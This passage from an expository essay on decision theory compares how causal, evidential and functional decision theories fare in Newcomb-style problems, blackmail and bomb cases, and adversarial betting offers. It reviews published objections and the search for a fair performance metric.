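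The argument depends on Susan's belief that neither her act nor her decision theory affects whether the lesion forms. Greene builds this belief into the imagined situation, where an independent process gives the lesion to a fixed share of the population. If a person's decision theory influenced the lesion, the case would have the same structure as Newcomb's problem.

| What the experiment varies | Closed boxes | Transparent boxes | Smoking lesion |
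|---|---|---|---|
| The act, with the prediction or lesion held fixed | Take both | Take both | Smoke |
| The act, with the prediction or lesion left free | Take one | Take both | Refrain, unless other evidence accounts for the correlation |
| The whole decision theory | Take one | Take one | Smoke |

The qualification in the second row matters to evidentialists. If the lesion makes Susan smoke by giving her an urge, and she has already noticed the urge, she may learn nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Schwarz finds convincing Ahmed and Price's argument that EDT would require her to refrain only in a highly unusual case.

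Greene's argument for varying whole theories begins with the fact that false beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can all stop people from reaching their goals. He finds it odd to count rationality as another obstacle, and argues that rational agents should tend to do best when everything else is equal. A causalist won't find it odd that rationality can be an obstacle, since she already accepts that being rational leaves an agent worse off in some situations.

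His method also runs into trouble when an agent's beliefs shift as it deliberates. In Gibbard and Harper's problem Death in Damascus, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and he knows Death has very probably predicted where he will be. The more confident he becomes that he will stay, the better fleeing looks, so an experimenter who wants to vary the man's act has no stable set of beliefs to make accurate.

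Varying his theory is easier, because nearly everyone dies whatever theory they use. If one city is more pleasant, the theories that recommend it do slightly better. In a variant by Ahmed, the man can pay $1 to choose by a coin toss that Death can't predict. Half of those who pay survive, so theories that recommend paying clearly do better. It isn't clear that the act of paying does better, because travelling to Aleppo after a coin toss seems to have the same effects as travelling there without one, apart from the lost dollar.

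### Plans, resolutions and binding

Choosing the best act at each step can turn out worse than following a policy, even when no predictor is involved. Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010) discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that all the offers are over in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, and the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, a loss of 10. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking the next one makes her slightly better off, so she should take it according to both CDT and EDT. If she follows either theory, she takes them all and ends up at −9. If she had stopped after the first ten, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in the Garden.

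Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, blame Eve's inability to bind herself to a plan rather than decision theory. Meacham objects that this excuse would also apply to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, because a causalist who could bind herself before the prediction would commit herself to taking one box. He rejects the excuse and proposes that if we expect the users of one theory to be generally richer than the users of another, we have a prima facie reason to favour the first. He accepts that causalists can consistently explain away the evidentialists' wealth, but doesn't find the explanation satisfying.

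Greene calls theories that begin from this thought "success-first" and discusses three that predate FDT. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if its holder can expect his choices to yield at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. He also held that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it. In Greene's restatement, if it is best at some earlier time to follow a plan that includes a certain act, the agent should carry out that act when the time comes.

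This proposal's weakness is that it doesn't say which earlier time counts. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to take one box if the agent plans before the prediction, and both boxes if it plans afterwards. Gauthier later retreated to a weaker view, on which an agent should follow a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never committed to the plan. This view still supports keeping promises, such as a promise to repay someone for help, but not carrying out a threat that didn't deter anyone, because that usually leaves the agent worse off than if it had never made the threat.

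In Edward McClennen's 1990 theory, the answer to the question of time depends on what the agent actually resolved to do. His "resolute chooser" works out the best plan, resolves to follow it, and later does so. If she learns of the prediction before it is made, she resolves to take one box and then takes it. But in the usual version of Newcomb's problem, she first hears about the prediction after it has been made. She has had no occasion to resolve anything, so under McClennen's theory she should take both boxes.

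Meacham removes the need for an actual resolution. His "cohesive" decision theory tells an agent to act as it would have bound itself to act from the standpoint of its initial beliefs, before it had any evidence. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem, and scores a strategy CS by

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × u(w)

where w ranges over the ways the world might be, u(w) is the value of each, and ic(w : CS) is the initial probability of w given the strategy. The colon is a placeholder. It can mean that the strategy is evidence for w or that the strategy would bring w about.

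Greene thinks the theory must use the causal meaning, since otherwise it would imply that Susan shouldn't smoke. But this meaning creates a problem in Newcomb's case. Suppose the predictor makes its forecast at noon on 1 July 2017. A one-boxing strategy can affect the forecast only if the agent is located before that moment, and an agent stripped of all its evidence doesn't know the date. If r is the initial probability of being located before the forecast, and the predictor is nearly perfect, a one-boxing strategy gains about r × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000. So the theory recommends one box only if r is above about 0.001. Greene doubts that an agent without evidence could have a definite probability for this. The recommendation also changes if the forecast moves to an earlier date, even though adopting a one-boxing theory remains just as profitable.

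### The case for FDT

FDT avoids the question about dates because an agent using it considers the output of its decision procedure, not what a strategy would cause from some point in time. Yudkowsky and Soares describe FDT agents as acting the way they would ideally have committed themselves to act, without the foresight or resources that real commitments require.

Their main argument is based on how much agents earn in several problems. An FDT agent earns more than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, and does better than an EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem, at least if EDT implies that the agent should not smoke. It also does better than both in a case devised by Derek Parfit, in which a driver finds the agent stranded in a desert. The driver is good at reading people, and will take the agent to town only if she expects to receive $1,000 on arrival. Once in town, agents that follow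 CDT or EDT would see no benefit in paying. The driver foresees this and leaves them in the desert, but she gives an FDT agent a lift because she foresees that it will pay.

In Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), FDT again does better than rival theories when predictors are accurate. Soares answers questions about that work and defends it more generally in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff developed FDT. He believes that agents get all their power over outcomes by making some outcomes contradictory. For example, a programmer writes an algorithm that searches for the best action so that it would be a contradiction for the algorithm to return a worse one. On this view, an agent that would refuse to pay blackmail makes it contradictory for an accurate blackmailer to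 target it.

### Objections from Schwarz and MacAskill

Schwarz finds FDT's advice about blackmail insane. He imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin him if it became public, and who can keep it quiet with a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts who will pay extremely well, though not infallibly, and the victim knows he will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how this could be relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

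He also devised a case in which he thinks FDT agents have worse lives. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather live miserably than not exist. So FDT tells him to have children and he ends up miserable, while a CDT agent in his position stays childless and content.

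The case depends on whether the father's choice is also supposed to vary. In Greene's test of theories, an agent that adopts a theory today can't affect what its father did. An FDT agent supposes a different output everywhere the procedure runs, including in the father. A commenter on Schwarz's post replied that FDT still comes out ahead because it makes the man's existence more likely. Schwarz saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. Who does better depends on whom the average includes. Among people who exist, those who follow FDT are more miserable. If the average also includes people who might have existed, and counts non-existence as a loss, families that follow FDT may do better.

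The philosopher William MacAskill's 2019 objection uses a case with much higher stakes. In the version in *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, an agent must take one of two transparent boxes, Left or Right. It sees a live bomb in Left, which will kill it if it takes that box. Taking Right costs $100. Omega has predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. Omega put a bomb there if it predicted the agent would take Right, and left the box empty if it predicted Left. Omega errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so it can't benefit later from a reputation for taking Left.

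FDT recommends Left. An agent with a policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb will almost always see one and pay $100. An agent with a policy of taking Left will almost always find Left empty and pay nothing, and will die only when Omega errs. If the agent values its life at L dollars, the policy of taking Left costs L ÷ 10²⁴ on average, so it does better than the policy of taking Right unless L exceeds 10²⁶. But the agent in the story can already see the bomb, so taking Left means dying to save $100.

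Defenders of FDT reply that the story covers only the one case in a trillion trillion in which the policy fails. An agent has to follow some policy, and any policy for acting under uncertainty will go badly in some cases. The commenter on Schwarz's blog goes further and claims that if the predictor never errs, an agent that would take Left can't see a bomb, so the terrible choice never arises. Schwarz answers that he meant the predictors in his own cases to be fallible, which makes those cases possible. The predictor in the bomb case is also fallible, so that case is possible too.

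Another reply is that the agent can't be sure it is real. Omega may have predicted the agent's choice by running a detailed model of the agent and showing the model a bomb. If the agent is that model, nobody dies when it takes Left, and its choice saves the real agent $100.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because it supports whichever choice the agent was already disposed to make. Suppose that Omega runs one model, which has the same experiences as the agent. If the agent is disposed to take Right, the model and the real agent will both see a bomb, so an agent that sees one should think it equally likely to be either. Risking its life to save $100 at those odds would be foolish. If the agent is disposed to take Left, the model is almost the only one that ever sees a bomb, so an agent that sees one can be nearly certain that it is the model and that Left is safe. The argument also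 fails completely if Omega predicts by a method that doesn't create anything with experiences.

Some critics deny that the policy's good average matters. According to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a 2026 critique, decision theories are about which decisions are wise, and questions about which dispositions to have or how to program an AI belong to another subject. One reader objected that this wins the argument by definition. The same issue, whether the rational thing to do can differ from what the best type of agent would do, comes first in the list of disagreements in an earlier critique, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*. Both sides can accept every number above for the bomb case and still disagree about this.

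### Which variable to set

A causal model makes it easier to see what each comparison changes. Sjölander writes such models as lists of equations, one for each variable. For the smoking lesion problem, let G be the lesion, A the act of smoking, Y cancer and U utility:

G := f(ε₁)

A := f(G, ε₂)

Y := f(G, A, ε₃)

U := f(A, Y, ε₄)

The symbol := means that the right side causes the left side. Each line has its own function f, and each ε stands for all the other influences on that variable. A particular agent is one set of values for the ε terms. To set A by intervention, we delete the second line and put the chosen value of A into the other lines. This can change Y and U, but not G. If we only observe A, we keep every line, and can infer something about G from the fact that someone smokes.

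Sjölander then adds two variables, M for the agent's own model of the world and D for the decision theory it follows. The agent uses M to calculate the expected utility of each act and picks the act with the highest. If D = EDT, it calculates the expected utility conditional on the act, and if D = CDT, it calculates the expected utility if an intervention were to set the act. Because D is a variable, we can intervene on the decision theory and let the act follow from it.

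Newcomb's problem, with F for the forecast, might look like this:

F := f(D, ε₁)

A := f(D, M, ε₂)

U := f(A, F)

Greene's three experiments correspond to three operations on these equations. Setting A does not change F, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. Observing A gives evidence about D, and so about F, which makes one-boxing look better. Setting D changes both F and A, and agents with a one-boxing theory earn more if the forecast is sensitive enough to D. MacDermott and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their mechanised causal graphs, which use separate nodes for a decision and the rule that produces it.

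The model doesn't determine which operation to use. Sjölander measures performance by setting D for a whole population, and proposes "personal decision theory", on which agents should maximise their own counterfactual utility as they model it. He proves that the theory is optimal by this measure under certain assumptions. The proof assumes that the measure is the right one, so it would not persuade a critic who thinks we should set A.

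FDT requires yet another operation, which Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, sets out next to CDT's. Write P(s ‖ x) for the probability that s would be the case if x were. Then

CDT(a) = Σ P(s ‖ the agent takes a) × U(a, s)

FDT(a) = Σ P(s ‖ the agent's procedure returns a) × U(a, s)

The procedure's output comes before both the act and the forecast and works like their common cause. Setting this output is different from setting D, which gives the agent another procedure. In FDT, we keep the procedure and suppose that it returned a different output.

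### If the program had returned something else

That supposition may make no sense for a deterministic program with a fixed input. Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at MIRI, argued this in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, published in October 2026 under the name jessicata. The title refers to the fable in which the mice agree to hang a bell on the cat and then find that none of them can do it.

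Suppose that a program, given a full description of Newcomb's problem, returns "one box". This is a mathematical fact that anyone can prove by working through the computation. It is also a mathematical fact that a program returns at most one output for each input. If we suppose that this program returned "both boxes" for the same input, we have a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. We could derive both that the closed box would be empty and that it would be full. Schwarz made a similar point in 2018, adding that the box would contain a round square.

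Taylor objects to supposing that the same program, working correctly on the same input, returned something else. We can still ask what the program would return for a different input, or what would happen if a hardware fault changed its output, because neither supposition contradicts any mathematical fact.

Yudkowsky and Soares said that working out what depends on a procedure's output is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, though elsewhere they described the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Levinstein and Soares say that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of suppositions about a procedure's output and of when two algorithms count as similar. Taylor thinks that the problem is philosophical and has no solution, because the question isn't well posed. If she is right, FDT is undefined, and so is any measure of success based on what an agent would have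 earned if its program had returned a different output. She limits her argument to the 2017 statement of FDT and does not address UDT and related proposals.

Her argument doesn't affect every comparison of programs. An engineer can write one program that takes one box and another that takes both, let the predictor examine each, and count the money. This involves no contradiction, because the programs are different. But to include FDT in the comparison, the engineer first has to say what an FDT agent would do. Everyone knows the intended answer in Newcomb's problem, but it is much less clear what FDT recommends if the predictor runs a program that only resembles the agent's. Schwarz raises a similar question about a single agent that faces two different problems. He asks whether we may hold fixed its answer to the second problem if we suppose that its procedure gave a different answer to the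 first.

Kocurek, who prefers CDT himself, is more hopeful. He points out that "the agent's decision procedure" can mean the particular function the agent actually uses, whose output could not have been different. But it can also mean whatever procedure the agent happens to use, just as "the president" can mean whoever holds the office. In this second sense, there is no contradiction in supposing that the agent used a different procedure and reached a different decision. Kocurek argues that this sense is enough to give FDT's usual verdicts, and that it suits human beings, who rarely know what procedure they use.

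It may not suit an AI system that can read its own source code and is certain which function it runs. Kocurek thinks the problem is solvable even in this case, but he leaves open which solution is best. He suggests that an agent supposing something impossible is considering a different interpretation of the words it uses to state the supposition. He also suggests that AI systems could learn from experience which assumptions about dependence yield the most utility across typical situations. The second suggestion would work without settling what the impossible supposition means, because training would compare how much utility systems with different assumptions actually get.

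Some of FDT's defenders now accept that it needs repair. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to a recent attack on the theory, grants that FDT may be underdefined and proposes that its supporters build well-defined variants that do what FDT was meant to do.

### The missing metric

Even when two decision theories are well defined, comparing their success requires a standard for when they face equivalent problems. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a method for constructing, for any decision theory, a problem in which some other theory does better. One response is to deny that the two theories face equivalent problems. But a standard of equivalence strict enough to block the method also affects familiar cases such as Newcomb's problem, where people have long compared the earnings of agents whose boxes have different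 contents.

The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* concludes that there is no well-defined fact about which decision theory is better, and compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language. That may go too far, because once we specify what varies, what stays the same and which problems count, there can be a fact about which program earns more. People can still dispute whether that is the right measure.

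Caspar Oesterheld observes in *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.* that decision theorists have no agreed metric for comparing their theories, and no way to assess whether one theory does better than another even on a single problem. This is why he considers the dispute at least partly philosophical. He also thinks it plausible that finding the right metric is "decision theory-complete", meaning about as hard as choosing a decision theory. He borrows the term loosely from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would provide a way to solve every other problem in the class.

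## Which problems count: cases that reverse the ranking

Measuring success also requires a set of problems. If the set contains only Newcomb's problem, EDT agents end up richer than CDT agents. Other problems reverse this ranking, and in some of them both kinds of agent do worse than agents that follow a third theory. Philosophers devised several of these cases to show that the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument proves too much.

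### Transparent boxes

When both boxes are transparent, CDT and EDT agents do equally badly, because both would take both boxes even if they saw the million, and the predictor usually foresees this. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that with a 99% accurate predictor, CDT and EDT agents average $11,000, while an FDT agent, which leaves the thousand behind only when it sees the million, averages $990,010.

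Evidentialists who point to their winnings in Newcomb's problem therefore have to explain why FDT agents earn so much more here. According to Schwarz, Ahmed answers that a return is foreseeable only if the agent can predict it from the evidence it has when it chooses. An agent that sees an empty box knows it won't get a million whatever it does, and an agent that sees a full one knows that taking both pays $1,000 more. So neither passes up a foreseeably better option by taking both boxes. Schwarz replies, as he does about Newcomb's problem, that this standard already assumes EDT.

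Wells describes a variant in which the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee not to look. An EDT agent that looked would take both boxes whatever it saw, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that. With a 90% accurate predictor, the agent would pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking. For any smaller fee, EDT agents still finish richer than CDT agents, who look and take both boxes. But agents that look and then take only the opaque box finish richer than both. Wells calls the theory these agents follow insane, because an agent following it would take only the opaque box even after seeing that it was empty. He thinks their wealth is due to the opportunities the predictor gave them. An evidentialist who agrees will find it hard to deny that the same is true of one-boxers in the original problem.

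### The baseball bets

In 2008 Arntzenius proposed a case in which CDT agents seem to do better than EDT agents. The Yankees play the Red Sox many times and win 90% of the games. Before each game, the agent must make one of two bets.

| Bet | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 | +$0.70 |
| On the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 | −$0.70 |

Before each bet, a perfect predictor of the bets and the games tells the agent whether it will win its bet. If the agent hears that it will win, a bet on the Red Sox pays $2 and a bet on the Yankees pays $1. If it hears that it will lose, the Red Sox bet costs $1 and the Yankees bet costs $2. An EDT agent therefore always bets on the Red Sox, and loses 70 cents a game on average. The announcement doesn't by itself reveal which team will win, so a CDT agent with no opinion about which bet it will make still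 gives the Yankees a 90% chance of winning. It bets on them and gains 70 cents a game on average.

Ahmed and Price first object that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. An agent that hears it will win its bet can bet on either team, and whichever team it picks will win the game. Such an agent can hardly go on believing that its bet has no influence on the game, but CDT recommends the Yankees only if the agent believes this.

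Their second objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. Red Sox bettors do better than Yankees bettors both among agents who hear that they will win and among agents who hear that they will lose. Yankees bettors are ahead overall only because they hear nine times in ten that they will win. This is the causalist's reply about unequal opportunities, but here evidentialists are making it, and they group people by what they know.

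Wells, who opposes EDT, also rejects the example, because the CDT agent must take its own plans into account. Suppose it hears that it will lose. It should then bet on the Yankees only if it thinks their chance of winning is above two thirds. But if it expects to bet on the Yankees and lose, it must think they will probably lose. A CDT agent that knows how it reasons therefore can't be sure that it will always bet on the Yankees, and it would pay a small fee not to hear the prediction, as an EDT agent would.

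### Two games with a fair coin

Wells wanted a case against EDT in which nobody could blame the opportunities. He therefore adapted Coin Toss, his game in which players take a box for free or pay $3,000 for it, and find either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The new version adds a predictor, which has forecast whether the player will buy the box, and a light:

- If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the player to take it for free, the light is on.
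- If the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the player to buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise the predictor sets the light by tossing another coin.

The player may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look. The table gives the average gains, calculated by EDT's method, if the predictor never errs.

| What the player has seen | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
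| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

If the light is on and the player buys the box, the predictor must have expected the purchase, in which case the light comes on only when the box holds the cheque. Buying therefore looks like a certain gain of $3,000, whereas taking the box for free leaves a one in three chance of the invoice. If the light is off, taking the box for free would mean it certainly holds the invoice, while buying leaves a one in three chance of the cheque. An EDT agent that looks will therefore buy the box either way, at an average loss of $2,000. It foresees this, pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free because it sees no reason to pay, and gains $1,000 on average.

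Everyone finds the cheque half the time, so unequal opportunities don't explain the difference. Evidentialists can answer that they lose only because they can't bind themselves in advance to take the box for free. Wells replies that CDT agents can't bind themselves either and do better anyway. Ahmed answers that the two agents begin with different evidence, since each knows which theory it will follow at the second stage. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the agents don't face the same problem. Weatherson thinks this objection would equally undermine the comparison in Newcomb's problem, but he also designed a game to avoid it.

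In Weatherson's game, only the player sees how a fair coin lands. The player announces "Up" or "Down", and then Demon, a nearly perfect predictor, guesses how the coin landed. Demon has already predicted the player's strategy, meaning what the player would announce after heads and after tails. If the announcement is uninformative or surprising, Demon guesses at random. The player's payoffs are as follows.

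| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, every theory recommends Up. After tails, the payoff depends on what Demon expected. If it expected Up, then Up pays 34 on average and Down pays 22. If it expected Down, then Up pays 40 and Down pays 44. EDT compares only the cases in which Demon was right, 34 against 44, and recommends Down. The version of CDT that Gallow defends adds the two possible payoffs for each announcement, which gives 74 for Up and 66 for Down, and recommends Up.

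An EDT player's announcements thus reveal how the coin landed, and the player gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always announces Up, so Demon has to guess, and the player averages 127. Arntzenius's version of CDT agrees with EDT about what to announce after tails and would also earn 42, so the result doesn't favor CDT in general.

The 400 in the top row accounts for most of Gallow's lead. Weatherson replaces it with a variable x. As long as x is above zero, both theories' recommendations stay the same, and Gallow's theory averages (108 + x) ÷ 4. This is more than EDT's average when x is above 60 and less when x is below 60. But x is a payoff for heads, and the theories' recommendations differ only after tails. The ranking therefore depends on a number that has no effect on what either theory recommends there.

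An evidentialist can point out that after tails she averages 44 and her rival 34. After heads they both announce Up, and she is poorer only because Demon can read her. This seems a fair defence of her choices, but the causalist defends two-boxing the same way. Weatherson limits his conclusion to theories such as EDT that judge each choice by its prospects from that point on. He doesn't claim that his game refutes theories that choose whole policies.

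### Paying for better news

Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because it recommends acts for the good news they bring. Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem illustrates this poorly, since FDT also recommends one box without valuing acts as news. In their own case, kidnappers have tossed a fair coin. They will release their captive, John, if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before then, he spends two rounds in a cell, and a light flashes in each round. The light is green with 90% probability if the coin landed heads, and red with 90% probability if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that any later flash will also be red. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds. John now sees red, and he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he does.

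If John doesn't pay, he should think the chance of torture is 90%. If he pays, he may be in the second round with a device that he has already rigged, so the red light is weaker evidence of tails. In a version of the case where one flash is bright and the other dim, so that he never has the same experience twice, paying lowers his estimate to about 86.7%. Torture is bad enough for this difference to be worth more than a dollar, so EDT recommends paying. However, the coin has already landed, and the kidnappers torture half of the captives whether they pay or not. A captive who always pays on seeing red spends $1.09 on average for no benefit. CDT and FDT both recommend not paying.

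Isaacs and Levinstein compare paying to wanting a migraine-warning service to send false alarms so that each alarm is less worrying. They acknowledge that EDT does better on average if we count flashes instead of captives. A smaller share of payers' red flashes precede torture, but only because payers create extra red flashes. They also grant that EDT would probably stop recommending payment if it required a choice to remain best once made, though they distrust such requirements because these sometimes rule out every option.

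Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar case, XOR blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised in 2015. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether this is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. An EDT agent who gets the letter pays, because paying means she has no termites. But termites are equally common among agents who pay and agents who refuse. If one house in ten has them, the habit of paying costs $900 on average. The evidentialist can again compare only people with the same evidence. Among those who get the letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000.

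### The adversarial offer

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case against CDT in which the agent willingly hands money to someone else, which doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

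The box the buyer chooses contains the $3 only when the prediction was wrong, so buying loses an average of 25 cents (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). EDT therefore recommends buying nothing.

A CDT agent treats the contents as settled. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller expected it to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ its probability that she expected no purchase. These add up to one. Box 1 is full unless she expected the agent to buy box 1, and likewise for box 2, so

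P(box 1 full) + P(box 2 full) = (p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

Two probabilities that add up to at least one can't both be below one half. The agent must therefore think at least one box is worth $1.50 or more, and under CDT it should buy. Once it has paid, it will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

In a second version the agent loses for certain. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A CDT agent treats its Tuesday choice as an event to predict. It expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so it pays the 20 cents. It would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. *Frustration and Delay* has a related case in which an agent may take one of two boxes now, or take a free $1,000 and choose between the same boxes five minutes later. A brain scan indicates which box the agent will end up taking, and the other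 box contains a million dollars. A CDT agent declines the $1,000 because it thinks it has a good chance of getting the million if it chooses now, but expects to miss it if it chooses later.

The reply about opportunities helps causalists less here than in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can say that they chose the best option available to them, but most buyers would have kept their dollar by declining. Causalists can still point out that when the seller correctly expects no purchase, both boxes are full, and the evidentialist who declines passes up a profit of $2.

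The seller needs to do only slightly better than chance, which matters because some causalists may doubt that anyone could predict them well enough. If her accuracy is ½ + ε, she profits by putting any amount between $2 and $2 ÷ (1 − 2ε) in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost against people over about 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic program is fully predictable to a seller who has read its code. An agent with a coin that nobody can predict would escape the original scheme, but the seller can prevent this by emptying both boxes if she sees it tossing the coin.

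Others try to change CDT. An agent could follow on Tuesday the policy it would have committed to on Monday. This avoids the certain loss, but not the average loss in the one-day version. It also makes what the agent should do depend on whether it had an earlier decision to make, however trivial. Alternatively, an agent could use a range of probabilities and judge each option by its worst case. It would then buy neither box, since either might well be empty, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer think this approach is worth considering.

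Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that the best form of CDT recommends buying. He thinks a choice should still look best at the moment the agent makes it. No option here does, so the agent should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average and does better than an EDT agent. If she can foresee it, Schwarz is inclined to say that not buying is better, but he can understand the view that rationality doesn't settle the question. This is a good defense of his version of CDT, but it doesn't help a designer whose machine must do something definite and whose code the seller can read.

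### Fair problems

A natural response to these reversals is to restrict the class of problems. Greene accepts only problems he calls theory-extensional, in which the conditions for reward or punishment may refer to what an agent does or would do, but make no essential reference to its decision theory. This excludes a problem in which a demon kills everyone who follows CDT, so that problem doesn't show that CDT is a bad theory.

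This condition excludes crude cases, but it doesn't settle the ranking of CDT and EDT, because all the problems in the next table satisfy it. The last column gives the average for the policy with the highest expected value before the agent observes anything or anyone predicts what the agent will do.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | Best policy in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accuracy | $11,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
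| Transparent boxes, 99% accuracy | $11,000 | $11,000 | $990,010 |
| Wells's light | $1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000 |
| Weatherson's game | 127 (Gallow's version) | 42 | 127 |
| John's red light, leaving aside torture | $0 | −$1.09 | $0 |
| Adversarial offer, no secret randomising | −$0.25 | $0 | $0 |

The procedure in the last column never loses, but this follows from the definitions. If payoffs depend only on chance and the agent's policy, some policy has the highest average payoff, and no agent can do better on average than one that follows it. Anyone who restricts the class of problems to these and takes the averages in advance has effectively chosen UDT before looking at any results.

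A causalist can reasonably object to the words "or would do". An agent facing a transparent empty box has lost a million because of what it would have done had the box been full. As in Newcomb's problem, the causalist may deny that the comparison is fair. One option dominates another if it sometimes does better and never does worse. Agreeing never to choose a dominated option wouldn't settle the dispute because, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, each theory has its own notion of dominance. Two-boxing dominates if we hold the forecast fixed, but not if we hold fixed the connection between the forecast and the agent's procedure.

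Even in the class of fair problems, a theory can lose. Skalse's method produces a losing problem for any theory, which he calls XDT. A transparent box contains $1,000, and the agent may take either it or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and contains $2,000 otherwise. There are three possibilities:

- XDT permits only the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000, and agents who take the opaque box get $2,000.
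- XDT permits only the opaque box. Its followers get nothing, and agents who take the transparent box get $1,000.
- XDT permits both. The opaque box is then empty, and a follower who takes it gets less than an agent who always takes the transparent box.

Whoever sets up the boxes needs to know what XDT recommends but nothing about the agent. Every agent finds the same boxes and gets the same result from the same act, so nobody can complain about unequal opportunities.

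One defence is that XDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would have got nothing if it had recommended the opaque one. Skalse considers this plausible but notes an odd consequence. The rival who takes the opaque box doesn't seem to be making a mistake either, so the right choice in the same situation would depend on which theory the agent follows. One could also exclude the problem by requiring that a policy have the same prospects for every agent who might adopt it. The policy of taking the opaque box fails this requirement, because a rival can adopt it and get $2,000, while XDT's followers would have found the box empty if XDT had recommended it. But this reasoning imagines XDT giving a different recommendation and lets the contents of the box change with it, which is the kind of supposition that FDT relies on and CDT rejects.

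A theorem in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) supports the same conclusion. By this theorem, no decision algorithm always satisfies counterfactual optimisation, which roughly means choosing what the agent's own beliefs rate as best. At best, an algorithm can satisfy it often. The paper compares this result to the "no free lunch" theorems about machine learning, according to which no learning algorithm is better than the others across all possible problems. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every appropriate problem, and accepts that one theory is better than another only relative to the problems under study.

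### How much each problem counts

If no theory does best on every problem, ranking the theories requires weighting the problems. For example, CDT comes out ahead of EDT if Wells's game with the light is more than about 490 times as common as Newcomb's problem. A designer therefore needs beliefs about how often the system will face each problem.

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue that winning can't supply such beliefs. They start with the least controversial standard, which is to avoid dominated strategies, those the agent is certain are worse than some alternative. The CDT agent that pays to cancel Tuesday's sale fails this test. But the standard excludes very little. By the theorems behind it, an agent is disposed to play a dominated strategy if its behaviour can't be represented as maximising expected value for any set of probabilities and values. The theorems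 don't specify which probabilities, so a designer who expects many Newcomb problems and one who expects almost none can both pass. An agent could also pass using ranges of probabilities instead of precise ones, as long as it chooses among plans in a suitable way.

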